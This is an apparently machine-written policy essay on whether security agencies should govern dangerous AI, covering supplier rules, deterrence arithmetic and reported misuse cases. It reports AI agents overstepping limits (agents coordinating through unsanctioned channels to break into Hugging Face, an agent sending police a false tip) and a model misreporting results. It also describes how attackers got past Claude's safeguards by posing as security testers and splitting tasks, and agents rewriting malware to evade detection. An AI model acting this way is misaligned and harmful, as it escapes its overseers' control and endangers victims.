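# Whether security agencies should govern dangerous AI, and what regulation can do against determined attackers

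## The question and the institutions involved

Some AI systems can help people break into computer networks, and some may be able to help them make biological or chemical weapons. Governments began building institutions to address this danger in 2023, starting with small testing units in civilian ministries. In 2025 and 2026 the United States moved much of the work towards its security agencies, whose main task is to protect the country from hostile action. These include intelligence, counter-terrorism and cyber defence agencies. In October 2026 President Donald Trump put Jay Clayton, who heads the US intelligence community, in charge of a new White House task force on AI. Clayton had already called the technology a "national security issue" in a television interview, as KUNR reported in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

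The case for such an arrangement depends on whether regulation can restrain people who intend to break it and, if it cannot, whether security agencies should take the lead.

What regulation can do against determined attackers and whether security agencies should govern dangerous AI are separate questions, but people who favour a security lead usually argue from the first to the second. They reason that a terrorist planning a massacre has already decided to ignore the law, so a new rule about AI won't change what he does. He has to be found, so the agencies that specialise in finding such people should be in charge. One can accept that the terrorist will ignore the law and still reject this conclusion. A supplier rule, meaning a legal duty on those who make or sell a model, a chip or a laboratory material, only needs the company to obey it. And somebody who thinks supplier rules work well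 might still want an intelligence agency to write them, since it knows things about attackers that a commerce ministry does not.

The Trump administration has been inconsistent on whether AI is a national security matter. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. A year later the president gave an intelligence agency a central part in judging AI models. Trump still resists tighter regulation, arguing that a slowdown could help Chinese firms and that federal law enforcement can deal with bad actors, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, objects to the national security framing altogether. He told the Associated Press, for *Staff at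 U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), that it makes model safety a matter of executive discretion and secrecy and neglects consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary now. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the word similarly, for particularly capable systems that can do many kinds of task. Since June 2026, US policy has also had a narrower category, the "covered frontier model", for models whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold that officials set through a classified process. Because only cyber capabilities count, a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at finding software flaws would not be covered.

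A dangerous capability is something a model can do that would materially help an attack causing mass harm, mainly in cyber operations and in biological or chemical weapons. The help must be material because an attacker can learn many things without AI. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much AI help increases someone's chance of completing a harmful task.

The evidence that AI is capable of cyber operations is fairly direct. Bengio and colleagues describe a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In April 2026 the developer Anthropic said its model Claude Mythos Preview could outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting such flaws. The evidence on biological weapons is less clear. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a weapon,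 though the tests did not show that they would. Bengio and colleagues also find it hard to tell how much material barriers still hold novices back.

Many of these capabilities also help defenders, since a hospital can use the same model as an attacker to find a flaw and patch it. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump therefore told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber defence tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

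Control over an AI model depends heavily on how its developer releases it. A developer that keeps the model on servers it controls can watch for misuse, refuse requests and close accounts. Users sometimes get round the refusals with a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. With an open-weight model, anyone can download and run the trained parameters, which are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Nobody can recall the model once it is released. Users can also remove its safeguards more easily and run it where no one is monitoring them, as Bengio and colleagues point out. An attacker who loses access to one company's model may therefore switch to an open-weight model, an older tool or a method that involves no AI, which is called substitution.

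A determined actor is a person, group or state that intends serious harm and is not deterred by laws against it. The term covers any level of skill, from a lone extremist with a laptop to a foreign military's well-funded hacking unit. A fraudster who would stop if he thought the police were close is not a determined actor. Criminal gangs are hard to classify because they break the law for a living but work hard to avoid getting caught.

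### Misuse, accidents and models acting outside their instructions

Misuse means that a person deliberately uses a model to do harm. An accident happens when somebody gives a model a harmless task and it does the task badly. In an unauthorised model action, a model competently does something that nobody with authority over it asked for or allowed.

Bengio and colleagues divide the risks a little differently. They put deliberate harm under "malicious use" and unintended failures under "malfunctions", which range from fabricated facts to loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. A separate category, "systemic risks", covers things like job losses. This grouping is fine for a scientific survey but less useful for deciding which agency should be in charge, because fabricated facts and loss of control need different kinds of people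 to deal with them.

Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to test AI agents (models that carry out many-step tasks with little human prompting), gave the Associated Press an example of an accident in which an agent books the right flight but makes a huge mistake along the way, and a tester who checks only the booking never notices. The best-known unauthorised action was far more serious. In July 2026, hundreds of supposedly isolated agents belonging to the developer OpenAI coordinated through unsanctioned message boards and broke into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models. The Federation of American Scientists recounts this in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), along with a second case in which an OpenAI agent got into the data portal of Australia's public healthcare system.

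Advocates of putting security agencies in the lead based their case on misuse. In his June 2026 order, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into a computer, but that section does not cover a model that breaks in without anyone's instruction. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, places the order in a longer shift from "safety", meaning building human values into models, towards "security", meaning protecting AI from external threats such as cyberattacks.

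Security agencies know how to trace people who misuse AI through their messages, payments, purchases and any accomplices. An AI agent that exceeds its instructions has no accomplices who could inform on it, and most of the evidence is in its developer's logs. Yet according to AFP, incidents of this second kind, beginning with the one at Hugging Face, strengthened Washington's worries about AI in the autumn of 2026.

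Security agencies can be of some use against runaway agents. A cyber defence agency has to close the same hole in a network whoever or whatever came through it. But spying on adversaries helps much less when there is no adversary. Some cases will also be hard to classify as either an attack or a runaway agent. An attacker could give an agent a vague instruction, and the agent could then do far more damage than the attacker wanted. It is also unclear how to classify the case, mentioned in passing by the Associated Press, of an agent that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide.

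### Regulators, security agencies and the bodies in between

A regulator sets duties, inspects the organisations bound by them, penalises those that fail to comply and publishes its reasons. The Associated Press offers the US car-safety regulator as a model. That regulator crashes cars carrying test dummies into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. Publication is important because it lets carmakers contest tests they think unfair and lets outsiders see whether the regulator has become too lenient.

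Security agencies start from a threat rather than a rule. They collect information in secret, warn the people in danger, disrupt plots, and prosecute or help prosecutors. They explain themselves much less, often with good reason, because revealing how they learned something can make them lose the source.

Clayton has worked on both sides. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, from 2017 to 2020, when it brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions and obtained over $10 billion in penalties and repaid profits. He later led federal prosecutors in Manhattan, whose cases included terrorism, espionage and threats to critical infrastructure. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* takes these details from his official biography.

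The United States has no regulator for frontier models like the one it has for car safety. According to KUNR, Congress has not passed a broad law regulating AI, though some states, including California, require transparency about its use. Instead, the country has a group of bodies with overlapping jobs.

The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps critical infrastructure operators defend theirs. The Director of National Intelligence, a post Clayton has held since August 2026, is the president's principal intelligence adviser and coordinates the intelligence agencies.

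The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a civilian unit in the Commerce Department that tests frontier models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It often has pre-release access, meaning it can test a model before the developer releases it. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump had by then ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

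Britain's counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*. It has no direct regulatory powers but is much better funded than the American unit. The Associated Press puts the American budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British one. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the British budget at closer to six times the American one.

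The UK National Cyber Security Centre, which helps organisations prevent and recover from cyberattacks, is part of GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency. UK AISI, which tests AI, sits outside the intelligence agencies, but the separation is not strict. It works with the centre, and Transformer reported that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became UK AISI's interim director in September 2025.

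The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. It is the closest of these bodies to a regulator for frontier models.

These institutions' powers do not always match these descriptions. CISA can issue binding directives, much like a regulator, but only to civilian federal agencies. The Commerce Department, a civilian ministry, formally made the June 2026 decision to block two of Anthropic's models.

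### What it means to lead

Officials and reporters use "lead" to mean coordinating other bodies, advising them, or holding the power to decide, and they often do not say which.

Clayton's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, leads by coordinating. Trump gave it the job of "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government", as quoted in Hindustan Times's *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. A coordinator calls meetings and divides up the work, while the other bodies keep their own legal powers. The force also advises, and its charter gives it 120 days to produce recommendations, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

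Transformer observes that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to advice from CAISI's testers.

Under Executive Order 14409, the Director of the NSA decides which models count as covered frontier models. He must consult other officials but does not need their agreement, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also concludes that he alone has final authority over the designation. This authority is narrow, since it does not let him decide whether a model is released.

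In the strict sense, a security lead means that a security agency makes the final decision on dangerous AI capabilities, while a civilian lead means that a civilian body does. By these definitions, Clayton's appointment does not by itself give the United States a security lead. But the force reports directly to the president and his chief of staff, and an adviser with that access may get his way more often than an official who has legal powers but no support for using them.

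### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

- October and November 2023: President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe and trustworthy AI. The UK held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and both countries set up AI safety institutes.
- 2024: OpenAI and Anthropic began testing partnerships with the US institute. Governments met for a second summit in Seoul.
- January 2025: Trump rescinded Biden's order on the day he returned to office.
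- February 2025: The UK renamed its institute the AI Security Institute.
- June 2025: Lutnick announced that the US institute would become CAISI.
- April 2026: Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days into his job.
- May 2026: Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI pre-release access, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their existing deals, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.
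- June 2026: Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The Commerce Department blocked two Anthropic models, and the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.
- July 2026: OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.
- August 2026: By the start of the month the White House had finished its voluntary framework for testing frontier models. It was still keeping the text confidential in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.
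- September 2026: Leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls and outside audits.
- October 2026: Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Eight days later came a report that his administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, which CNA carried as *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.
- December 2026: The companies that signed the accord met US officials about carrying it out. They undertook to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and wanted their oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*

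## The argument that regulation cannot bind terrorists and hostile states

The reasoning that leads from the lawlessness of attackers to a security lead has five steps:

1. Determined actors ignore prohibitions.
2. Hostile states lie outside the law's reach.
3. Rules on AI therefore burden only the people who obey them.
4. Only bodies that can find attackers and stop them reduce the danger.
5. Those bodies, the security agencies, should therefore lead in governing dangerous AI.

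Few people defend the whole argument. Opponents of regulation tend to use its early steps to argue that new rules are pointless, and often say little about who should be in charge. Several security officials accept that attackers will ignore the law but still want safeguards built into AI models.

### Who holds it

The investor Marc Andreessen gave an early version of this argument in *Why AI Will Save the World*, a 2023 essay published by his venture capital firm, a16z. He dismisses four fears about AI, including killer machines and mass unemployment, but accepts a fifth, that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm. He thinks a ban would be hopeless because AI, unlike plutonium, is easy to get. It is "math and code" that anyone can learn from free courses and open-source software, so stopping its spread would take something like a world government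 watching every computer. He would rather have governments enforce existing criminal laws, which already cover hacking the Pentagon and making a bioweapon, and he knows of no proposed bad use of AI that is legal. He also wants governments to use AI for defence, including "hunting terrorists".

Trump has taken a similar line in office. According to Anews' *Trump cites Justice Department, FBI as guardrails against artificial intelligence risks* (2026), he told Time magazine that the Department of Justice was his guardrail, and that he also had the FBI if "they", apparently the AI companies, "do bad things". Two weeks earlier he had claimed that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over those companies, though CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) pointed out that it was unclear which rules he meant. Clayton,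 his intelligence chief, has extended the argument about foreign states to all AI development. He rejected calls for a pause because other countries would carry on, KUNR reported.

John Cohen, a former head of intelligence at the US Department of Homeland Security, says in CBN News' *Former DHS Intelligence Chief Warns AI Could Shrink Attack Planning* that AI policy is "not a technology issue" and belongs to national security, homeland security and law enforcement. This is close to the argument's conclusion that security agencies should lead. But he also calls for governments and AI companies to put universal safeguards in place, which suggests he thinks safeguards can affect terrorists.

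Philip Zelikow, a historian who directed the US commission on the September 11 attacks, told the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, that banning AI research "would probably be futile". He wants the US government to study, in secret, the worst things an adversary could do with frontier AI and to prepare countermeasures, much as scientists may need to grow a virus to make a vaccine. His argument supports giving security agencies a large role in research, as well as in catching attackers.

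In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also start from national security, but they reject the hands-off approach as neither credible nor coherent on those grounds. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They agree that terrorists are hard to deter, and they expect hostile states to break any treaty that nobody can verify. But they argue that since governments cannot rely on changing what terrorists want, governments should limit what terrorists can do by controlling AI chips, protecting model parameters from theft and having companies build safeguards into their models.

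### Rules that do not need the attacker's obedience

Determined actors do largely ignore prohibitions. The law against murder did not stop Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Former members of Boko Haram have described using commercial AI models to make bombs more lethal, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*.

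But an attacker who ignores the law may still need something from people who obey it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI safeguards to the screening done by companies that make DNA to order. If a customer asks for the DNA of a known pathogen, the company can refuse, however little the customer respects the law. An AI company can likewise refuse to help with a weapon, or close the account of somebody who keeps asking. Regulation can reach the company because, unlike the attacker, it has offices, bank accounts and managers who want to avoid being taken to court.

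Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, evidently thinks such safeguards matter. After his annual speech in October 2026, he said that AI might help "comparatively low sophistication actors" if the guardrails on models fail to work as intended, as quoted in LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*. Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government, made a similar point in 2023. He wanted developers to imagine a teenage neo-Nazi in the room with them and to "hardwire the defences" against what he would do, according to OODA Loop's *AI poses national security threat, warns terror watchdog* (2023). Both men work on terrorism, and they expect AI companies to do part of the work of preventing it.

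The claim that hostile states are beyond the reach of the law is true of their own officials. An American court can do little about a foreign military officer who stays at home, but if his unit uses an American company's model over the internet, American law can require the company to cut it off. A state can also train its own model, which a terrorist cell can't realistically do, and Zelikow warns that adversaries might train models on data that private companies never use. So a duty on American AI companies will usually do less against a capable state than against a lone extremist. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, described the underlying problem at the Doha Forum: "A model released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere." In the same speech, reported in CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*, she endorsed the view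 that regulation will lag behind the technology but also urged developers to open their labs to testing.

Andreessen's comparison of AI with plutonium applies to states as well as terrorists. He is right that people can learn the mathematics freely. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that the most capable models also need huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make and which governments can track because they are physical objects. Both can be true, so a supplier rule will probably do the most good while a capability still requires a frontier model, and less once an ordinary model has it.

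Rules burden law-abiding users, who have to prove who they are, wait for approval or put up with a model that refuses a harmless question. But rules that mostly burden honest people can still prevent some harm. Airport screening, for example, keeps some guns off planes, even though honest passengers bear nearly all the inconvenience.

The objection is stronger when the honest users are defenders. If a rule stops a hospital from using a model to repair its network, while the attacker finds another model, the rule has made the hospital less safe. How much this matters depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Andreessen expects defenders armed with AI to make the world much safer. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers often have the advantage, because an engineered virus can spread faster than a cure can be developed, and because power grids and water systems may run unpatched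 software for years. They would let a technology spread widely if it favours defence, and restrict it if it favours attack and could cause catastrophic damage. Their reasons are stronger for biology than for cyber operations, where they admit that frequently updated software such as the Chrome browser can resist attacks better.

### Deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial

Deterrence by punishment threatens an attacker with consequences such as prison or retaliation. Deterrence by denial makes an attack hard enough that it no longer looks worth trying. Criminal law relies mostly on punishment, so Andreessen's point that every bad use of AI is already illegal is less decisive than he suggests.

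A simple model makes the difference clearer. Suppose that an attacker values success at B and has a probability s of succeeding. The attempt costs him K in money and effort. With probability c the authorities catch him, and he then suffers a punishment that he regards as a loss of F. If he weighs these things up, he attacks when

sB > K + cF

Governments that rely on punishment try to raise c or F. Governments that rely on denial try to lower s or raise K.

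For a suicidal attacker, F is close to zero because he expects to die before anyone can try him, so doubling the prison sentence adds almost no deterrence. A hacker who works for his own government may be very afraid of prison, but c is close to zero while he stays at home, because his government won't hand him over and may well promote him. In both cases the punishment term is close to zero. Denial can still influence these attackers, because they still weigh their chance of success and the money and effort an attempt takes.

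Denial can also work on an attacker who doesn't calculate his odds. A fanatic who badly overestimates his chances will go ahead, but he's more likely to fail if he can't get a capable model. Strictly speaking, this is prevention rather than deterrence.

McCallum's account of the past 25 years fits this. Many terrorists have wanted chemical, biological or radiological weapons, he said, but getting them "hasn't been easy". That difficulty explains the failures of people who were willing to die better than fear of prison does. We can't tell from his remark how much of the difficulty came from rules on suppliers, since these weapons also take skill that most terrorists lack. The difficulty also explains why he worries about AI, which might supply some of the missing skill.

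The threat of punishment still deters many people around the attacker, such as money launderers, careless chip dealers and AI executives, because they usually have something to lose. Trump's threat to use the Department of Justice is therefore more likely to restrain AI companies than terrorists. But prosecutors need a law that the company has broken, and if no law requires safeguards, a company that leaves them out may not have committed a crime.

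Governments can threaten a state with retaliation even when they can't arrest the people who work for it. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a version of this called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first by spying and hacking and in the extreme by bombing data centres. This combines denial, since sabotage would disable the project, with punishment, since rivals might also threaten things unrelated to AI. The proposal is meant for great powers building their own AI systems and would do little about a small group using somebody else's model. Hendrycks and colleagues say it works only if dangerous capabilities stay with rational actors. Retaliation also requires knowing who attacked, and they expect AI to make some cyberattacks harder to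 trace.

### A worked example

The remaining claim about attackers is that only bodies able to find and stop them reduce the danger. The arithmetic below helps assess this claim, using numbers invented for illustration.

Suppose 100 would-be attackers each have a 5% chance of success, so that 5 succeed on average. A rule on suppliers then blocks 60 of the attackers from the model they wanted. Half of those 60 give up, and the other 30 switch to a weaker model that gives them a 2% chance. The 40 attackers the rule missed produce 2 successes on average (40 × 5%), and the 30 who switched produce 0.6 (30 × 2%). The total falls by 48%, from 5 to 2.6, even though none of the attackers obeyed a rule.

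If detection stops half of all attackers, it alone reduces the total to 2.5. The rule alone leaves 2.6, and adding detection halves that to 1.3.

If all 60 blocked attackers can switch to an equally good model, 100 people again have a 5% chance each and the rule achieves nothing. Detection would still halve the total. Open-weight models are the obvious substitute. In a test by Tech Against Terrorism, two open models with their safety training removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorism, according to The Media Line's *Saudi Arabia Warns AI Is Becoming a Counterterrorism Threat*.

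For attacks that could kill thousands, people care more about whether any will succeed than about the average number of successes. If every success rate is 100 times smaller and 100 would-be attackers try each year, the expected number of successes per year, λ, is 0.05 with neither measure, or one every twenty years on average. If the attacks are independent and the rate stays constant, the chance of at least one success in ten years is 1 − exp(−10λ).

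| Arrangement | Successes per 100 attackers, original rates | Chance of at least one success in ten years, reduced rates |
|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | 5.0 | 39% |
| Supplier rule alone | 2.6 | 23% |
| Detection alone | 2.5 | 22% |
| Both | 1.3 | 12% |
| Supplier rule alone, with an equally good substitute for everyone it blocks | 5.0 | 39% |

This gives considerable support to supplier rules. The rule does almost as well as a detection system that catches half of all attackers, which is a demanding target for any security agency. The rule also becomes more valuable if detection gets worse. Cohen claims that plans which once took a decade to develop now take hours, leaving much less time to discover a plot. If detection caught only a quarter of attackers, detection alone would leave 3.75 successes at the original rates, and adding the rule would cut that to 1.95.

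The rule can still be worthwhile even if it does some harm to defenders. Suppose it slowed network repairs and so raised every remaining attacker's chance of success by the same proportion. Those chances would have to nearly double, from 5% to about 9.6% and from 2% to about 3.8%, before the rule did more harm than good. But if a perfect substitute were available, any harm to defenders would make the rule worse than no rule.

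A sceptic of rules can reply that the example favours the rule by treating all attackers alike. If 10 of the 100 are skilled, with a 32% chance of success each, and the other 90 are novices with a 2% chance, the expected total is still 5. But if the rule permanently stops 60 novices and none of the skilled attackers, it prevents only 1.2 successes and leaves 3.8. The most dangerous people are probably also the best at finding another model. This is a serious problem for the rule, but detection has the same problem because clumsy plotters are the easiest to catch.

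The figure of 1.3 also depends on detection working equally well on people who have switched models. It may work less well on those who run an open-weight model unmonitored on a private computer. If detection catches half of the 40 attackers still using the original model and none of the 30 who switched, 1.6 attacks succeed. Combining the two measures still works better than either alone, but by a smaller margin.

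Security agencies can fairly point out that detection does not depend on which model an attacker chose, since an informant who hears about a plot can report it whether the plotters used a frontier model, an open-weight model or a library book. Even with both measures, the chance of a successful attack within ten years is 12%, which is high if success means a pandemic. Some of the remaining work, such as stockpiling vaccines and repairing software, belongs to neither regulators nor security agencies. A risk of that size can also make far more intrusive policing look attractive, a possibility the philosopher Nick Bostrom explores in his vulnerable world hypothesis.

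So the claim that only security agencies reduce the danger is false whenever attackers blocked by regulation give up or have only less effective alternatives. How often that happens can only be settled by evidence, and the answer can change within months when a developer releases a new open-weight model.

### From being needed to being in charge

If the sceptics were right about all of this and only detection worked, security agencies would be indispensable. But it still wouldn't follow that they should decide how to test models, which ones companies may release or what standards a developer has to meet, just as needing detectives to catch arsonists doesn't mean that detectives should write the building code.

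These jobs require different things. To find a plotter, an agency needs informants, intercepted messages and officers who can make an arrest. Testers need to understand AI models and work with biologists or hackers who can recognise a dangerous answer. Whoever decides whether to release a model has to weigh the danger against what hospitals, researchers and businesses would lose without it. Whoever sets standards has to let developers read them, or the standards will be of little use.

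Security agencies know things that would improve these decisions. If an agency learns that a terrorist group keeps failing at one step in making a toxin, testers should check whether a model helps with that step. This is a good reason for the agency to brief the testers, and perhaps to have staff work alongside them, but a much weaker reason to let the agency make the final decision.

Britain's new AI Threat Assessment Centre separates assessing threats from deciding how to respond to them. McCallum announced the centre, which sits inside MI5, in October 2026. It draws on UK AISI, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre, according to UA.News' *MI5 establishes AI threat assessment center in the UK*. Its job is to tell real threats from exaggerated ones and rank them. McCallum said that the government, not the centre, would decide how to respond, as the Egyptian outlet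 El Balad reported in *جهاز الأمن الداخلي البريطاني*. The centre is also meant to stop departments from issuing conflicting assessments. McCallum added that MI5, MI6 and GCHQ work closely with UK AISI, according to Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026). The centre is too new to have a record, but its design shows that a government can take the threat very seriously and give an agency a large role without letting it decide the response.

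Some advocates of a national security approach divide the work similarly. Hendrycks and colleagues would build their chip licensing system on existing bodies such as the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Zelikow wanted the Trump administration to keep the testing skills that the American and British AI safety institutes had built together, whatever it thought of regulation. He also observed that private companies have the most expertise in frontier AI, which makes it hard to argue that intelligence agencies understand models best and should therefore judge them.

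Anyone who wants security agencies to lead therefore needs a further reason. Secrecy might be one, if agencies could not share what they know about attackers with a civilian body that makes the decision. But governments can give civilian officials security clearances, so it would have to be shown that clearances are not enough. Speed might be another, because somebody may have to act on a dangerous model before several departments have finished consulting each other. That would justify giving some official the power to halt access for a few days in an emergency, but it would not settle who should decide afterwards whether the model goes back on sale.

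## What terrorists, criminals and states have done with AI

Most of what the public knows about attackers' use of AI comes from the companies whose models they used. Those companies hold the logs, rarely show them to outsiders and choose which cases to publish. They also have an interest in looking vigilant, and perhaps in making their models look powerful. Anthropic accounts for a large share of published cases, possibly because it publishes more than its competitors rather than because people misuse its models more.

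### States

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic's investigators found a group using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to break into computer networks. They labelled the group GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of them. The fullest account is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

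A human operator chose each target. Claude then mapped the network, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. A person decided whether to go ahead with the break-in and what to steal. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours on a stage that needed two to ten minutes of the person's time. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

The operators got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent on its own. But Claude reported stolen passwords that did not work and presented public information as a major discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

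The attack went on long enough to trigger Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days the company closed accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

Outsiders had trouble checking this account because Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attacking computers. Investigators who publish a hacking case usually list these so that other organisations can see whether the same group hit them. The security researcher Toby Murray complained about the omission in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*. Some researchers called the account overstated or even "made up", according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). Without these details, both the attribution to China and the 80 to 90% figure rest on Anthropic's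 word, though the omission doesn't show that Anthropic invented anything. Nobody disputes that the tools were ordinary, and Anthropic itself says that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source software.

A Russian espionage campaign from 2026 is much better corroborated by outside sources. In July Microsoft (2026) described hackers who took control of guest Wi-Fi in hotels and similar venues in several countries and used it to steal passwords and install spyware. Microsoft attributed the campaign to part of Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service, and found that AI supported a significant portion of the work. The security firm ReliaQuest had already reported some of the same activity. Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help, so its account is not fully independent of theirs, but it analysed the malware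 itself and published details that defenders could use.

Two months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave more detail on how the hackers, whom it calls GTG-20006, had used Claude. They targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and were especially interested in military drones. They also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa. Their AI agents watched for signs that security software had recognised the group's malware, then rewrote the malware until the software no longer recognised it. Defenders used to slow such groups down by publishing ways to recognise their tools. Anthropic thinks a capable attacker can now, at least in theory, rewrite the tools faster than defenders can respond.

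Google can see what people ask its Gemini models and what its investigators find on the networks of hacked companies that hire them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described a North Korean group that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test ways of exploiting them. The report also examined malware aimed at Ukrainian organisations that contained harmless AI-written filler, apparently to disguise its purpose. One program contained 32 separate checks of the computer's daylight saving setting. Such repetition is good evidence that AI wrote some of the code, but it doesn't show whether the disguise worked.

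It is sometimes hard to tell whether a hacker works for a state. Anthropic found a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about fifty organisations, including foreign governments. At least two members were undergraduates, one of whom was applying for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. In one month, one of the group's automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about. Anthropic calls the operation espionage but does not show that a government ordered it.

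States have also used AI for propaganda. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic had Claude write pro-Russian material for a local radio station. Anthropic learned of him from All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project that tracks Russia's mercenaries, and confirmed his activity from its own records.

Some of the state users worked for the kind of agency that might be put in charge of AI. Anthropic closed 16 accounts it tied to Iranian paramilitary and domestic security bodies, and others it tied to Chinese police and state security offices that were tracking dissidents. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. He had it designed to produce a dossier on any phone number without requiring a court order. These are foreign agencies under different laws, so the cases are weak evidence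 of how the NSA or GCHQ would behave, but they show that a security agency can itself be the determined actor that regulation is meant to stop.

Official cyber agencies have added less to the public evidence on attacks. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese AI companies of systematically copying American models' abilities, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. That accusation concerns building rival models rather than hacking hospitals or ministries.

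### Criminals and hacktivists

Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts that it later analysed for cyber misuse. Of these, 67.3% had used AI to make attack tools such as malware, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The percentage covers only the people Anthropic caught, who may be clumsier than those it missed.

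Criminal cases in 2025 included a large extortion operation run with Claude Code and a North Korean scheme to get jobs by fraud. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a third case, in which someone with only basic coding skills sold AI-written ransomware, which is malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. This is the clearest example of uplift among the three, because the seller apparently could not have written the ransomware alone.

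By 2026 the operations were faster. Anthropic investigated several hackers it suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to leak it. One downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and other secrets that programmers had left inside. Another broke into a software company and used that access to steal data belonging to about 200 of its customers. He then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another break-in, a single stolen token led to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

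The same criminals stole their victims' API keys, which give software access to an AI model through the owner's account. They used the keys to run new attacks, so the victims paid for the computing and the activity appeared under the victims' names. Another criminal, a Russian speaker, attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but every attempt to reach the model failed.

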